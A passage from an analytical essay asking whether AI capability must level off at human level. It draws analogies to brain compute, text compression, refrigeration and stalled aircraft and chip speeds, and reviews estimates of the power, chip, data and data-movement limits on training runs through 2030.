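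We also cannot infer the compute needed to train a model from the compute needed to run a brain. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would use about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years, less than twice Chinchilla's training compute. The range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above that range. People still outperformed the best models on many long tasks.

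Evolution may have done some of the brain's training in advance, the estimates of brain computation may be too low, or current training methods may be less efficient per operation than the brain's learning. Carlsmith gives the example of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which trained on about 5 million games of Go. A person playing ten games a day would need almost 1,400 years to match that.

Light can travel at a speed that objects with mass cannot reach, because it has no mass. A defender of the comparison could argue that brains may be like light, and language models like objects with mass. The defender would then have to identify a property of language models that limits them as mass limits objects, and that developers cannot remove. Learning only from human text is the obvious candidate, but developers already add images, rewards and tools. This version of the comparison therefore depends on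 premise 4, that no change of method, data or measure changes the limit.

There is also no obvious reason for a general limit to lie at human level. Carlsmith lists constraints on the brain's evolution, including the brain's volume and energy supply, the size of the genome and the impossibility of starting from scratch. None of these applies to a data centre in the same form.

### Closer comparisons

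Text compression is a better comparison because it is mathematically the same problem as prediction. With a suitable code, a model with a lower loss can store text in fewer bits, and Shannon proved that no lossless code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy. But reaching that limit can take almost no computation. Suppose a source produces A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each. Its entropy is 1.5 bits per letter, and writing 0 for A, 10 for B and 11 for C uses exactly 1.5 bits on average.

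When a compressor has to learn the probabilities from examples, the number of examples it needs grows without bound as it approaches the entropy. For a coin with an unknown bias, the average gap from the entropy after n tosses is about 1/(2n) nats. Halving the gap takes twice as many tosses, and no finite number closes it. This matches the behaviour of reducible loss, although text is far harder to learn than a coin. But compression gives no reason to place human ability at the limit, since people are poor at predicting text and would be far from the limit as compressors.

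Cooling towards absolute zero is closer to the history of AI methods. No finite process reaches absolute zero, and heat gets harder to remove as the temperature falls. With surroundings at 300 kelvin, removing one joule of heat from an object at temperature T takes at least 300/T − 1 joules of work, which is 99 joules at 3 kelvin and 999 at 0.3 kelvin. Each type of refrigerator also has its own practical limit. Pumping the vapour off ordinary liquid helium cools it to about 1 kelvin, while a dilution refrigerator, which uses a mixture of two helium isotopes, reaches a few thousandths of a kelvin.

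So one cooling method levels off, another reaches lower temperatures, and absolute zero remains the ultimate limit. But water freezes at 273 kelvin, where removing a joule of heat takes at least 0.1 joules of work. We can make ice even though we can't reach absolute zero. Premise 3 requires human level to be like absolute zero, and the shape of a cooling curve doesn't show whether human level is more like the freezing point of water.

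Progress can also stop far from any fundamental limit. Airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s, largely because airlines cared more about saving fuel than about speed. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound until 2003, so the technology existed, but few airlines wanted it.

Processor clock speeds have been flat since 2004, according to an article on AI hardware in Asterisk. Physical constraints, such as the heat that faster chips produce, were part of the reason. But higher clock speeds had also become a poor investment, because manufacturers could get more computing power by adding cores. By the article's figures, peak operations per second rose 90,000-fold in 20 years, while the speed of reading data from memory rose only 30-fold.

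Aircraft are a better comparison for sceptics about AI progress to use than the speed of light. Models could stop short of human level at some kinds of work because the next improvement costs more than buyers will pay, and this might not be predictable from the earlier trend. But progress could resume if the price fell or the work became more valuable.

### What limits the size of training runs

Physical constraints limit how much compute developers can use. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow by 2030.

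| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Supply of chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI judged that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to be the first constraint, followed by chips. The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s with a total power capacity of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but more efficient chips would cut the power required by a factor of 4, lower-precision arithmetic by 2 and longer training by 3. It would therefore need about 200 times as much power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

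No single planned site would supply that much. The largest on Epoch AI's November 2026 list, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028. According to Epoch AI, the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the record would be about 3.6 gigawatts when Fairwater is finished. Growth would therefore slow unless companies start larger projects soon. A developer could also connect several sites for a single training run.

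Moving data sets a more distant limit. Training consists of a series of updates, and each one has to go through every layer of the network in order. If an update takes at least one second, a nine-month run can fit at most about 23 million updates, however many chips the developer buys. Using more text in each update helps only up to a point. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) estimates that, with the technology of the time, chips would spend more time waiting for data in runs above 10²⁸ FLOP, and that runs above 10³¹ FLOP would be infeasible.

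Better technology can raise these limits. The Asterisk article, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, calculated that slow memory could limit growth in training compute to a factor of 3 by 2030, but said that more efficient algorithms might loosen this limit. Grok 4's training run was already about 25 times the size of GPT-4's.

A more recent forecast, Vladimir Nesov's *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), puts the largest pre-training runs at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031, which is still far below 10³¹. These are one forum writer's estimates, since developers rarely publish such figures. But the 2026 figure is plausible for current hardware, because the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s running at 40% of their peak speed for 100 days would give about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Nesov also expects a shortage of text from 2027 onwards. By 2031, developers would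 have only a fifteenth of the fresh text they wanted, and would compensate with models about four times larger and about four passes over the same text.

Epoch AI reports growth of about 5 times a year since 2020, while Nesov's figures imply about 2.8 times a year after 2026. That slowdown would fit the growth in chip supply. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Developers' compute use can grow faster than supply for a while if they take a larger share. But if their use grew fivefold a year while supply grew 2.5-fold, a share of 25% would reach 100% in two years.

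After that, the supply would have to grow faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that this would require dramatic economic changes, because companies already spend almost $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by five of the largest technology companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies can borrow the difference, and an August case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But lenders and investors can change their minds, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment among the most likely reasons for a slowdown, along with regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

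These constraints limit how much compute developers can use, but they do not determine how much a given ability requires. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would lower the reducible loss to about 0.034 nats, a seventh of Chinchilla's, if developers had 3.3 quadrillion tokens of suitable text. Whether that would be enough for human-level work depends on the kind of work and the method used.

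The two kinds of limit interact when an ability needs more compute than anyone can supply. In the earlier example of a model that writes 10,000 tokens before a reader identifies it, Hoffmann and colleagues' constants gave a requirement of 1.3 × 10³³ FLOP, or 130 times the data-movement limit of 10³¹. The replication's constants gave 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is just within that limit. On the first estimate, developers could not train such a model with that method and current technology. But the requirement would still be finite, and a method that needed 130 times less compute would fit within the limit.
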